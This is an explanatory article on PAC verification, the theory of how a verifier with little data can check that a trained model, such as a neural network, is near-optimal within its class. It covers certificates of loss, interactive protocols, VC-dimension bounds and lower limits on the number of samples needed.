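# Can a verifier confirm that a delivered neural network is near-optimal? PAC verification and its limits

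## What it means to verify a trained model

PAC verification is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how someone with little data can check a machine-learning model that someone else has trained. It draws on two ideas from the 1980s. Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning describes what it takes to find, with high probability, a rule that makes few errors on data from an unknown source. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier exchanges messages with a powerful party that may be lying. The verifier has only a small chance of accepting a false statement. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) combines these ideas.

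The standard illustration is the sale of a model. In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a lecture at MIT, Shafer (2026) describes a seller who has supposedly collected a lot of good data and trained a good model on it. The price is $1,000,000, the seller reports 80 percent accuracy on a validation set (examples held back from training), and the buyer has to decide whether to accept. The accuracy alone isn't enough to judge the model, because 80 percent may be about the best anyone can do when predicting from a scan whether a tumour will return, but it is poor for telling cats from dogs. Shafer therefore compares the model with a benchmark, which in PAC verification is the best model in a stated class.

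Verifying trained models is of commercial interest. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, point out that users of large pre-trained models depend on a handful of companies and have no guarantee that those companies trained the models appropriately. Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, imagine a service that collects data, trains a model and then proves to the client that the result is good. The client would need only a small independent sample to check the proof.

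### Loss, classes and the best a class can do

The theory starts from a distribution D, the source of the examples on which the buyer will use the model. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input such as a scan and y is its correct label, 0 or 1 in the simplest case. The buyer and seller learn about D by drawing samples, without needing a description of it, and the buyer can draw far fewer than the seller. A hypothesis h is a trained model seen as a function from inputs to labels, and its loss L(h) is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example from D. If the seller's 80 percent accuracy holds on D, then L(h) = 0.20.

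A hypothesis class H is the set of models under comparison. For neural networks a natural choice is to fix an architecture and let H contain every function that some setting of its weights computes. The optimal loss L(H) is the lowest loss that any member of H achieves on D (strictly the infimum, since there may be no single best member). A hypothesis is near-optimal, with tolerance ε, if

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

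Near-optimal means close to the best function in a class H, so it doesn't measure how accurate a model is. Suppose H contains only two functions, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1, and the two labels are equally common. Both functions are then optimal in H but useless, because each is wrong half the time. The buyer therefore has to consider the choice of H as well as the model's gap to the best function in it.

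The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the usual measure of how rich a class is. There are 2^k ways to label a set of k inputs, and H "shatters" the set if, for each labelling, H contains a function that produces it. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters. For example, the threshold functions on the real line, which give the label 1 to every number at or above some cut-off and 0 to every number below it, have d = 1. A suitable cut-off gives a single point either label, but no cut-off gives the smaller of two numbers the label 1 and the larger the label 0.

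To find a near-optimal member of H with probability at least 1 − δ, for an arbitrary distribution, a learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples. A verifier with that many samples could find such a model without the seller, at least if computing time were not a constraint. Verification is therefore interesting only when it needs far fewer samples.

There are two cases, depending on what is assumed about L(H). In the realizable case, some model in H has zero loss. In the agnostic case, nothing is assumed about L(H), which could be 0.1 percent or 40 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues focus on the agnostic case.

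### The definition

The verifier V and the supplier P (the "prover" in the technical papers) each have their own access to D and their own private randomness. They take turns sending messages, as many as the protocol prescribes; in the simplest protocols the supplier sends a single message with a hypothesis and some evidence. At the end V outputs either a hypothesis or the word "reject". Goldwasser and colleagues call a class H α-PAC verifiable, for a number α ≥ 1 and a family of distributions, if there is a pair of algorithms V and P that meets the following conditions for every D in the family and every ε, δ > 0:

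- Completeness: after interacting with the honest supplier P, V outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis h for which L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε.
- Soundness: after interacting with any supplier whatever, V outputs a hypothesis with L(h) > α·L(H) + ε with probability at most δ.
- Double efficiency: the running times and sample sizes of both V and the honest P are polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ), and possibly in parameters of the class such as its VC dimension.

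A verifier can be sound by rejecting every supplier or complete by accepting every supplier, so the difficulty is achieving both at once. Completeness only has to hold for one particular supplier, who follows the protocol and runs in polynomial time. Soundness has to hold against suppliers who have unlimited computing power and may know D exactly, which the verifier never will. The soundness guarantee relies on the verifier keeping its samples and random choices private, and does not assume that any computation is too hard for a cheating supplier.

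δ limits how often the verifier accepts a bad model, which differs from the share of accepted models that are bad. If every seller cheated, every accepted model would be bad, however small δ was.

The factor α loosens the benchmark. With α = 1, the accepted model must be within ε of the best in the class. With α = 2, if the best model in the class errs on 10 percent of examples, the verifier can accept one that errs on 20 percent, plus ε. The million-dollar model could then pass with twice as many errors as necessary. The extra error allowed grows with the best achievable loss, L(H), and is zero when L(H) = 0. The looser version matters because protocols for it are sometimes easier to find. The first protocol for a generalized class of threshold functions, for example, had α = 2. From here on, α is 1 unless stated otherwise.

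The verifier V can output a model other than the one the supplier proposed, even one outside H. A protocol is "proper" if the output always belongs to H. For a buyer who has been offered a finished network, the relevant case is the one where V only accepts or rejects that network. The supplier may also have better access to the data than the verifier. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which the supplier can ask for the correct label of any input it chooses, while the verifier sees only random examples.

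Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, separate three settings by the distributions D for which the guarantees hold. In distribution-free verification, completeness and soundness both hold for every D. In distribution-specific verification, both hold only when the inputs follow one named distribution, such as the uniform one. In testable verification, soundness holds for every D, but completeness holds only under the named input distribution. A buyer who guesses the input distribution wrongly may then reject an honest seller but is still protected against bad models. In distribution-specific verification, a wrong guess voids that protection too.

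Papers also differ in what they mean by "efficient". Goldwasser and colleagues require both parties to run in polynomial time, but, as Ngo and Kim note, the literature on delegated learning mostly counts samples and pays less attention to computation. For neural networks, a method that needs few samples can still need far too much computation. The completeness condition assumes that an honest supplier can find a near-optimal hypothesis in reasonable time.

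### An easy term and a hard term

The condition L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε compares two quantities that are very different for the verifier, though they look alike.

L(h), on the left, concerns one fixed function, so the verifier can estimate it by drawing fresh examples, running the model on them and counting the errors. The model errs on each independent example with probability L(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, on the order of 1/ε² examples are enough to estimate L(h) to within a small fraction of ε with high probability. This number does not depend on the model's architecture or how many weights it has. The estimate is reliable only if the examples are new to the supplier, who must have committed to the model before the verifier drew them. The number of examples is also close to the minimum. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for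 Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) proves that, unless the loss is near 0 or 1, no help from a supplier can reduce the number of fresh samples below that order.

L(H) depends on every function in the class, so near-optimality means that every f in H satisfies L(f) ≥ L(h) − ε. A single model that beats h by more than ε refutes this, but to confirm it the verifier has to rule out such a model among all possible settings of the weights, nearly all of which nobody has tried.

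Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose loss is 15 percent, which could be excellent or very poor for its class. Suppose the tolerance is 1 percentage point. If the best member of H errs on 14.5 percent of examples, the model is near-optimal, and a buyer cannot get a much better one from H. If the best member errs on 3 percent, the model makes five times as many errors as the best member. Testing the left-hand term gives 15 percent in both cases, and taking more samples only makes that estimate more precise.

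When H is a rich class, the verifier cannot estimate L(H) in the same way, by finding the member of H that does best on its small sample. Suppose D picks its inputs evenly from a large set that H shatters, and consider two ways in which the labels might arise. In the first, a single coin toss fixes each input's label permanently. Since H shatters the set, some member reproduces all of these labels, and L(H) = 0. In the second, a fresh coin toss decides the label every time an input turns up, so no function can do better than chance and L(H) = 1/2. As long as no input appears twice in the verifier's sample, both cases produce a list of different inputs with random labels, which some member of H fits with zero errors. The verifier therefore cannot determine from the sample whether L(H) is 0 or 1/2.

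Delivering a model h from H already shows that L(H) is no higher than L(h), but the verifier also needs a lower bound on L(H). The supplier could help provide one, but a supplier with a mediocre model has a reason to overstate it, because a bound that is too high makes the model pass for the best available. A sound protocol therefore needs evidence for the bound that the verifier can check with few samples, which researchers call a certificate of loss. Whether such certificates exist depends on the class.

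### When the best model makes almost no errors

In the realizable case, the hard term L(H) is zero, so the condition becomes L(h) ≤ ε and the verifier only needs to count the model's errors. In the test given by Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier draws on the order of 1/ε² samples and accepts if the model gets at most a fraction 0.9ε of them wrong. If ε is 10 percent, the cut-off is 9 percent. A model whose true loss is at most 8 percent then passes with probability at least 9/10, and one whose true loss is above 10 percent fails with probability at least 9/10. For a true loss in between, either result is allowed.

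Learning in the realizable case takes at least on the order of d/ε samples. The number of samples the verifier needs does not grow with d, so verification can save arbitrarily many samples. This saving depends on the supplier. Without one, deciding whether H contains a perfect model or only models with loss at least ε can be a difficult problem, with a large literature of its own. The supplier removes this difficulty by producing the model.

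Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the same test works even if the optimal loss is not zero, as long as L(H) ≤ ε/2. Soundness doesn't depend on this assumption. Loss is never negative, so a model with L(h) ≤ ε also satisfies L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε for any class. The assumption ensures that an honest supplier can pass. For example, suppose the tolerance is 10 percent and the optimal loss is at most 5 percent. If the supplier's model is within 3 percentage points of the best, its loss is at most 8 percent, and the verifier accepts it with high probability.

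When a network makes almost no errors, a buyer can confirm that it is near-optimal by counting its errors, without any further protocol or theory of the class. Suppose a network that reads printed digits misreads 3 in 1,000 images in the buyer's own data, and the buyer will accept an error rate up to 5 in 1,000 above the best possible. Since no function can make fewer than zero errors, the network is near-optimal among networks of its architecture, among all larger networks and among all functions.

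This argument works only when the model's loss is no greater than the buyer's tolerance. Any model with loss 0.20 is within 0.20 of the best, so a buyer with a tolerance of 20 points could call the million-dollar model near-optimal too, but that would add nothing to the statement that it is 80 percent accurate. A buyer for whom errors are serious may find 3 in 1,000 too many if 1 in 1,000 was possible. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the error count alone can't show that the model is near-optimal, and the verifier again needs a lower bound on the best achievable loss.

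Nobody can assume in advance that a task is of the easy kind, because L(H) depends on D, which the buyer knows only through a few samples. L(H) may be high because the inputs don't contain the information that fixes the label, because the people who supplied the labels disagreed with one another, or because no setting of the weights computes the right function. Success on a similar task is at most weak evidence, since it concerns a different distribution. A perfect score on the training data is even weaker evidence, because a class of VC dimension d can fit any labels on some set of d inputs, including labels from coin tosses. The buyer confirms the assumption afterwards, when a delivered model passes the test. If the model fails, with a loss of 15 percent against a tolerance of 1 percent, the buyer cannot tell from the test whether the supplier was careless or honestly delivered the best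 model in the class for a hard task. The theory therefore has to deal with the agnostic case.

### Why proof of correct training is not enough

A seller might instead offer a cryptographic proof that the model was trained as agreed. *ZKBoost* (2026) constructs such proofs for a popular method of training decision trees. There, soundness means that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the agreed algorithm yields the delivered model. This definition doesn't require the dataset to reflect the buyer's distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues give two ways the model can be poor even though the proof is valid. The seller may have used skewed or poor data, deliberately or by accident. Or the data and computation may both have been faultless but training still ended badly, for instance because the network got stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small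 change improves even though much better settings exist.

Ordinary protocols for delegated computation check whether an output follows from a fixed input that both parties know. In PAC verification, the input is the distribution D, which the verifier can only sample. A sound PAC verifier must reject a poor model even if the supplier carried out every step correctly. It may also accept a good model from a supplier who ignored the agreed procedure, since the definition places no condition on how the model was produced.

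PAC verification also concerns the average over D, so it leaves open whether the model is right about the particular scan in front of a doctor. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses that separate problem by training models to prove to a fixed verification algorithm that each answer is correct.

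## Threshold functions, where near-optimality can be certified

For threshold functions on the real line, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a certificate of loss, a lower bound on L(H) that the verifier can check. The certificate consists of two points on the line and one number.

### One threshold

Suppose a blood test gives each patient a reading, and the label is 1 for patients who have a disease. H contains every rule that classes patients as ill when their reading is at or above some cut-off. A supplier delivers one of these rules, and the verifier measures its loss as 16 percent. To show that no cut-off does much better, the supplier states that 15 percent of all patients are ill but have a reading below 40, and that another 15 percent are healthy but have a reading of 60 or more. A cut-off of 60 or below wrongly classes all of those healthy patients as ill, and a cut-off above 60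 wrongly classes all of those ill patients as healthy. Every rule in H therefore has a loss of at least 15 percent, so the delivered rule is at most 1 percentage point worse than the best.

In general, the supplier names two points a ≤ b and a number ℓ. Let A be the examples with an input below a and the label 1, and let B be the examples with an input at or above b and the label 0. If A and B each have probability ℓ, then L(H) ≥ ℓ, because every threshold errs on all of A or on all of B. The verifier can estimate these probabilities itself by counting how many of its own samples fall in A and in B. If the true probabilities differ from ℓ by η in total, the bound weakens to L(H) ≥ ℓ − η. On the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to estimate both these probabilities and the loss of the delivered rule.

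The blood test is a favourable example, because a gap of 1 point is possible only when the best cut-off makes nearly all its errors on one side. Suppose instead that the best cut-off errs on 16 percent of patients, split evenly between ill patients with readings below it and healthy patients with readings above it. No certificate can then establish a lower bound on error above 8 percent. If the supplier moves a above the best cut-off to enlarge A, b has to move up too, so B can't exceed 8 percent. If the supplier moves a down, A can't exceed 8 percent.

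A certificate for half the optimal loss always exists, provided no single reading has positive probability. As a dividing point moves along the line from left to right, the share of patients who are ill and below it grows from zero, while the share who are healthy and above it shrinks to zero. Where the two shares are equal, each is half the loss of the threshold at that point, and so at least half the optimal loss. The protocol that Goldwasser and colleagues build on these certificates therefore has α = 2.

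For a single threshold, verification doesn't save samples. The class has VC dimension 1, so a verifier could find a good cut-off by itself with about as many samples as it needs to check the certificate.

### Checking many thresholds at once

The saving appears when the class contains many thresholds side by side. For example, the hospital might divide its patients into d groups and choose a separate cut-off for each. Goldwasser and colleagues model this by cutting a stretch of the line into d unit intervals, each with its own threshold. This class has VC dimension d, and learning it takes on the order of d samples for a fixed tolerance. A supplier can provide d small certificates, one per interval, whose numbers ℓ₁, …, ℓ_d add up to a lower bound on the loss of the whole class.

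The verifier uses identity testing, a statistical method for checking samples against a complete description of a distribution, because estimating all 2d probabilities one by one would again take about d samples. The supplier's certificates provide the description by assigning a probability to each of the 2d regions and to one further cell for everything else. The tester has to accept if the description is very nearly right and reject if it is off by more than a set amount. With n cells, this takes on the order of √n samples.

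Identity testing can use so few samples because it can rely on how often two samples land in the same cell, without estimating each cell's probability. Suppose a supplier claims that 10,000 cells are equally likely. Among 500 samples, about 12 pairs should then share a cell. If only half the cells ever occur, the expected number is about 25. The verifier can notice the excess even though it has seen at most one cell in twenty.

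With this test, the verifier needs on the order of √d·log d samples for a fixed tolerance. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even learning to within a factor of 2 (α = 2) takes on the order of d/log d samples, so the looser benchmark alone does not explain the saving. They prove the same lower bound for a tester with no supplier that only has to decide whether the optimal loss is below one value or above a higher one. Their proof turns a counting problem into a threshold problem. Take a distribution over at most d items in which every item that occurs has probability at least 1/d. Its samples can be used to generate labelled examples for which the optimal loss equals the number of items that occur, divided by 2d. Estimating the loss then amounts to counting the items that occur, which Gregory and Paul Valiant had shown takes on the order of d/log d samples.

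The supplier makes the verifier's task easier by committing to a number for every interval, because checking a full description takes fewer samples than estimating an unknown total. But the identity test is guaranteed to accept a description only if it is far more precise than the verifier's own tolerance, so an honest supplier needs on the order of d³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, which is many more than learning would take.

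### Removing the factor of 2

Mutreja and Shafer remove the factor of 2 by changing what the supplier sends. Their method works for functions that give the label 1 inside at most d intervals and 0 elsewhere, and also for the d side-by-side thresholds. The supplier divides the line into about d/ε equally likely cells and reports how often each label occurs in each cell. The verifier checks this table with an identity tester, then computes for itself which union of at most d intervals fits it best.

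The table does not record where in a cell each example lies, but this causes little error. A union of d intervals has at most 2d endpoints. In a cell without an endpoint the function is constant, so the table gives its errors there. The table may not determine the errors in cells with endpoints, but there are at most 2d of these, and Mutreja and Shafer make the cells small enough that together these hold about ε/6 of the probability. Once the table has passed the test, it gives the loss of every function in the class to within ε/2. A buyer who has been offered a particular union of intervals can use the same table to estimate L(H) and see how far the offered function is from the best.

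The verifier uses on the order of √d/ε^2.5 samples, and Mutreja and Shafer prove that no class of VC dimension d allows a better dependence on d. The honest supplier needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ samples, up to a logarithmic factor. If d is a million, √d is a thousand and d² is a trillion, ignoring constants and the tolerance ε. The arrangement therefore makes sense only if the supplier collects data on a much larger scale than the verifier.

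Mutreja and Shafer attribute the result to the low "surface area" of these functions, meaning that the label changes in few places, and suggest that similar proofs might work for other classes. Bun and colleagues have since given a protocol for disjoint unions of k rectangles in several dimensions, again for arbitrary distributions. They use a weaker form of identity testing, which compares the real distribution with the described one but only has to detect differences that some function in a limited class would reveal. This helps in high dimensions, where ordinary identity testing can need exponentially many samples.

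### Hiding known answers among the questions

In the protocols described so far, the supplier has more data than the verifier, but of the same kind. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a protocol for a supplier who can ask for the label of any input.

The inputs are strings of n bits, and the class consists of "Fourier-sparse" functions, which are defined in terms of parities. A parity is a function that indicates whether the number of 1s among some chosen bits is even or odd. There are 2^n parities, and every function on n-bit strings is a weighted sum of them. A function is t-sparse if at most t of the weights are nonzero. The class is broad and includes decision trees of limited size. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely and that some fixed function f, which may lie outside the class, determines the labels. They measure loss by the average squared difference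 between the prediction and the label.

The best t-sparse approximation to f keeps f's t largest weights. If the verifier knew which parities had these weights, it could estimate each weight from random examples and assemble a near-optimal function. An unnecessary parity on the supplier's list is harmless because the verifier will find that its weight is small, but if the list omits a parity with a large weight, a much better function could exist without the verifier knowing. Under the widely held learning parity with noise assumption, no efficient method can find the parities with large weights from random examples alone. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find them efficiently, but it needs labels for inputs it chooses.

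The verifier therefore runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm itself and sends its queries to the supplier. It mixes in inputs from its own random sample, whose labels it already knows, and constructs the queries so that the supplier can't tell which ones these are. If the supplier returns a wrong label for one of these inputs, the verifier rejects. A few undetected lies don't matter, because the algorithm takes majority votes over many answers. A supplier who lies often enough to hide a large weight has some chance of being caught in each round, and the verifier repeats the procedure until the chance of escaping every time is small. The number of samples and the running time are polynomial in n, t, 1/ε and log(1/δ) for both the verifier and the supplier, and α = 1. The function that the verifier outputs may have more than t non-zero weights.

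*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* generalizes this idea. Suppose a verifier has 100 questions that it can fix in advance, each of which looks like a random input on its own. It places one known example at a random position among them. A supplier who lies about one answer has a 99 percent chance of going undetected in one round, but less than a 1 percent chance of going undetected through 500 independent rounds. For Q questions, the method needs on the order of Q² random examples. The verifier can use it to find the t largest weights, up to an error ε, from a number of examples that is polynomial in t/ε and does not depend on n.

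The same work covers two further classes, both for uniformly distributed inputs:

- A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its n input bits. The verifier needs 2^k examples, times a polynomial in k/ε, however large n is. The factor α is 1.
- Constant-depth circuits built from AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates are a much richer class. The verifier needs a quasi-polynomial number of examples, which grows faster than any polynomial in n, and α is a power of log n.

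The factor α for circuits can make the guarantee meaningless. With about a thousand input bits, log₂ n is about 10. Even if α were only that large, the verifier could accept a function that errs on 50 percent of inputs when the best function in the class errs on 5 percent.

All these guarantees hold only for the uniform distribution, which is a serious restriction in practice. Most strings of bits don't encode a medical scan, for example, so no doctor could label them for the supplier. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* also gives a protocol for arbitrary classes and distributions, but even the honest supplier may need unlimited computing power to run it.

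### A class where the supplier saves the verifier nothing

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct classes for which a proper verifier, which outputs only members of the class, needs as many samples as a learner, up to a logarithmic factor. Each class is a suitable random selection of functions on a set of 2d² points, where each function labels exactly half the points 1 and the rest 0. Its VC dimension is at most on the order of d·log d.

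The hard case arises when every example has the label 1 and only the distribution of the inputs is unknown. If all points are equally likely, every function in the class errs on exactly half the examples, so all are optimal and the verifier has to accept one of them from an honest supplier. Suppose instead that the inputs come only from the half of the points that one function in the class labels 1. That function makes no errors, while every other errs on at least a quarter of the examples. A dishonest supplier can still behave as if all points were equally likely and offer a poor function as the best available.

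To tell these situations apart, the verifier must detect that its samples come from only half the points. A sample gives almost no sign of this until some point appears twice, which takes on the order of d samples when there are 2d² points. Before then, the sample fits many members of the class equally well. A verifier that accepts a function when the inputs are spread evenly over all the points would also accept it when they come from only half of them, and in that case the function would almost always be the wrong one.

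This lower bound depends on the verifier being proper. A verifier that could output any function could choose the one that always answers 1, which makes no errors in either situation. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how much being able to output any function helps in general. Mutreja and Shafer think it likely that some classes are equally hard for every verifier, in which case the VC dimension alone would not determine how hard verification is.

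### Scores for the training data of a network

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) gives a protocol of this kind that involves trained neural networks. Its guarantee is about estimates of how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, not about the networks themselves. A company could use these estimates to decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data. Accurate estimates take a lot of computation; one earlier project trained three million small image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset.

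For each subset x of the N training examples, let f(x) be some output of the network after training only on x, such as its confidence in the right answer for one test image. An attribution gives every training example a score and predicts f(x) with a linear function of which examples x includes. Its loss is the average squared error over random subsets. The class H therefore consists of these linear functions, and an attribution is near-optimal if its loss is close to that of the best set of scores. An attribution can be optimal even if the network performs poorly.

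Measuring the loss of the supplied scores isn't enough to show that they are near-optimal here either. Karchmer and colleagues give an example in which the supplied scores have an error of 0.22, but others with an error of 0.022 exist. A company that pays people in proportion to their scores could halve all the scores and save half the money, and a verifier who measured only the error would not detect it.

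For linear functions, the verifier can estimate the optimum without finding the best scores. Like any function of N yes-or-no choices, f is a weighted sum of parity-like terms. Let B_k be the sum of the squared weights on terms that involve k training examples. A linear function can match the terms with k = 0 and k = 1 exactly and can't reproduce any of the others, so the lowest possible loss is

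L(H) = B₂ + B₃ + … + B_N.

To estimate this sum, the verifier uses a method by Saunshi and colleagues. It takes a random subset x and makes a second subset x′ by redrawing the membership of each example with probability 1 − ρ. The average of f(x)·f(x′) over many such pairs is

h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + … + B_Nρ^N.

At ρ = 1 the two subsets are identical, and h(1) is the sum of all the B_k. The verifier estimates B₀ and B₁ by measuring h at a few small values of ρ and fitting a quadratic curve. Subtracting these estimates from h(1) gives the optimal loss.

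Each value of f requires training a network, so Karchmer and colleagues measure the verifier's work in training runs. Without help, the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε³ runs. In their interactive protocol, it sends the supplier a list of subsets and random seeds, and the supplier returns the trained networks. The verifier then repeats a secret random selection of these runs and stops if any result differs. This check may miss a few false results, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that they barely change the estimate. The verifier also trains some networks of its own to measure the loss of the supplied scores. In total, it needs on the order of 1/ε² training runs, however large the dataset is.

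For a tolerance of 0.1, which would be enough to expose the scores in the example, that means about a hundred runs, ignoring constants. A tolerance of 0.01 requires about ten thousand. The verifier must therefore have enough compute for many full training runs, which rules out the largest networks. Training must also be repeatable, but parallel computation on graphics processors can give slightly different networks from the same seed. Karchmer and colleagues suggest comparing the networks' outputs or losses in that case. The protocol uses networks only to produce values of f, so it never has to search through weight settings.

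### A short reason why nothing does better

*Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) states a general condition under which one such protocol works. The verifier must be able to estimate both a hypothesis's loss and a quantity that bounds the optimal loss from above and below. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound determines α. For a single threshold, the largest certifiable ℓ satisfies ℓ ≤ L(H) ≤ 2ℓ, which explains the factor of 2. For attribution scores, the sum of the B_k equals the optimal loss, so the factor does not appear.

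In each class where verification takes little data, some structure gives a short reason why no function in the class has a loss below the claimed optimum, and the verifier can check that reason. Points on a line have an order, a union of intervals has few endpoints, and the best sparse function depends on a short list of parities. The randomly selected functions on 2d² points have no comparable structure, so their verifier has to learn about the distribution almost from scratch.

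## What the verifier would need for a network with a million weights

Now let H be the class of functions that a single network architecture can compute. Thresholds, intervals and attribution scores have short certificates because of their structure, and nobody has found similar structure in this class. Estimates of how much data a verifier needs therefore come from general theorems and depend on how rich the class is.

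### How rich a class of networks is

Much of the theory concerns networks of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that a network with W weights in L layers has VC dimension d at most on the order of W·L·log W. They also constructed networks with VC dimension at least on the order of W·L·log(W/L), so the upper bound can't be improved much.

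The upper bound comes from counting labellings. To shatter m inputs, the network must be able to produce all 2^m labellings of them as its weights vary. As long as no unit switches on or off for any of the inputs, the outputs are polynomials in the weights, and polynomials can change sign in only a limited number of ways. Bartlett and colleagues show that the number of labellings is at most about (11·m·L)^(W·L). This is less than 2^m once m exceeds a threshold on the order of W·L·log W.

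The lower bound uses a construction that stores labels in the binary digits of a network's weights. Each input specifies one weight and one digit position, and the network outputs the digit at that position. Since the weights can hold any digits, the network can give these inputs any labels. In one version of the construction, a network with eight layers and a million weights stores ten digits in each of about 978,000 weights, and so shatters nearly 10 million points. Deeper networks can read more digits from each weight. With a billion weights and 98 layers, the construction can store 304 digits in each of about 966 million weights, far more than the 16 or 32 bits computers normally use for a weight.

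Transformers, the networks behind current language models, take a sequence of T tokens (words or parts of words) and use attention to combine information from different positions. Yang, Srebro and Li proved in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) that transformers giving a single yes-or-no answer have a VC dimension of at most order L·W·log(TW), and that some come close to this bound. Longer inputs therefore have little effect on the bound. For a billion weights, going from a thousand tokens to a million raises the base-2 logarithm from about 40 to about 50.

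These bounds are for "hard" attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest score. Real transformers use softmax attention, which spreads over all positions in varying proportions. Yang and colleagues leave it out because softmax can imitate sigmoid units, for which the VC dimension can be much larger. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyze softmax attention with weights of unlimited precision in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*. They show that, for a fixed architecture, the VC dimension grows no faster than the fourth power of the input length, and they construct an example in which it grows at least linearly. Doubling the input length might therefore multiply d by as little as 2 or as much as 16.

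A simpler bound avoids these difficulties. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* notes that the VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, because shattering d points takes at least 2^d functions. A network with W weights, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2^(16W) settings, so its VC dimension is at most 16W, or 16 million for a million weights. This bound holds for any depth, input length or kind of attention.

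### A lower bound for every class

Mutreja and Shafer proved that verification can't save more than a square root in d. For any class of VC dimension d, a verifier that has to be right for every distribution needs at least

(C·√d − c)/ε²

labelled samples, where C and c are constants and the permitted failure probability δ is 1/3. The bound holds however much data and computing power the supplier has.

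The proof uses a distribution D that draws its inputs evenly from d points that H shatters. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the points can be labelled in two ways. With fair labels, a new coin toss decides the label each time a point turns up, so every function has a loss of 50 percent. With biased labels, each point has one label that turns up 52 percent of the time. A coin toss decides in advance which label that is, and the verifier doesn't know the result. Since H shatters the points, some function in H gives every point its more likely label and has a loss of 48 percent. In this case, the verifier may accept only functions with a loss of at most 49 percent.

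Suppose a dishonest supplier always behaves as an honest one would if the labels were fair. When the labels are fair, the verifier has to accept, and the function it accepts has a loss of 50 percent. When they are biased, it has to reject or find a function with a loss of at most 49 percent. One can therefore tell whether D's labels are fair or biased by running the protocol with this supplier and then measuring the loss of any accepted function on about 1/ε² more samples. The supplier can be simulated without data, by tossing coins. So if the verifier needed few samples, few would be enough to tell fair labels from biased ones. Liam Paninski showed in 2008 that this takes on the order of √d/ε² samples.

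The square root arises because only points sampled more than once help the verifier detect bias. A single label from a point gives no information, because the point's preferred label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two labels from the same point agree 50 percent of the time if the labels are fair and 50.08 percent of the time if they are biased. If d is 200 million and the verifier draws 25 million samples, about 1.6 million pairs of samples share a point. Bias adds about 1,250 agreeing pairs, while chance typically shifts the count by about 625 in either direction, so the verifier can barely detect the bias. With 10,000 samples, it would probably not see any point twice.

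The table gives orders of magnitude for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. It uses d = W·L·log₂ W for weights of unlimited precision, with 10 layers for the smaller network and 100 for the larger, and d = 16W for 16-bit weights. These are the largest values the bounds allow, so a particular architecture may need less.

| Network | VC dimension d | Learning: d/ε² | Verifying near-optimality: at least √d/ε² | Checking accuracy: 1/ε² |
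|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million weights, unlimited precision | 200 million | 2 trillion | 140 million | 10,000 |
| A million weights, 16 bits each | 16 million | 160 billion | 40 million | 10,000 |
| A billion weights, unlimited precision | 3 trillion | 30 quadrillion | 17 billion | 10,000 |
| A billion weights, 16 bits each | 16 billion | 160 trillion | 1.3 billion | 10,000 |

If one person takes ten seconds to label an example, 10,000 labels take about 28 hours, and forty million take more than 50 years of full-time work. The constants could change these figures considerably (the formula would give 140 million samples for the example with 25 million), but the minimum number of labels needed to verify near-optimality would still grow with the square root of d, whereas checking accuracy takes the same number for every network.

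Networks may need more samples than this minimum. Mutreja and Shafer showed that the number needed for unions of intervals grows only as √d, but a proper verifier for the randomly selected classes needs on the order of d samples. The requirement for networks could be anywhere between √d and d.

People routinely train networks with a million weights on far fewer than 160 billion examples. The table's figures for learning are so much higher because they cover finding a near-optimal network for any distribution, including one designed to be difficult. Successful training on photographs shows only that a network can do well on photographs. The lower bound for verification also comes from an artificial distribution, and real data may be easier.

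### A certificate from the best fit to a sample

In principle, the verifier can certify a lower bound on L(H) for any class with the supplier's help. The verifier draws a sample S of m labelled examples and shows it to the supplier, who then proves that every network in H mislabels at least a certain share of S. We write L_S(f) for the share of S that a network f mislabels.

To see why this bounds L(H), let f* be the best network in H for the distribution D. Since f* depends only on D and H, the examples in S are fresh data for it, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

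L_S(f*) ≤ L(f*) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The lowest loss that any network achieves on S can't be higher than the loss of f* on S. Therefore

L(H) ≥ min L_S(f) − √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

where the minimum is over all f in H. (If H has no best member, the same argument works with one that is as close to the best as desired.)

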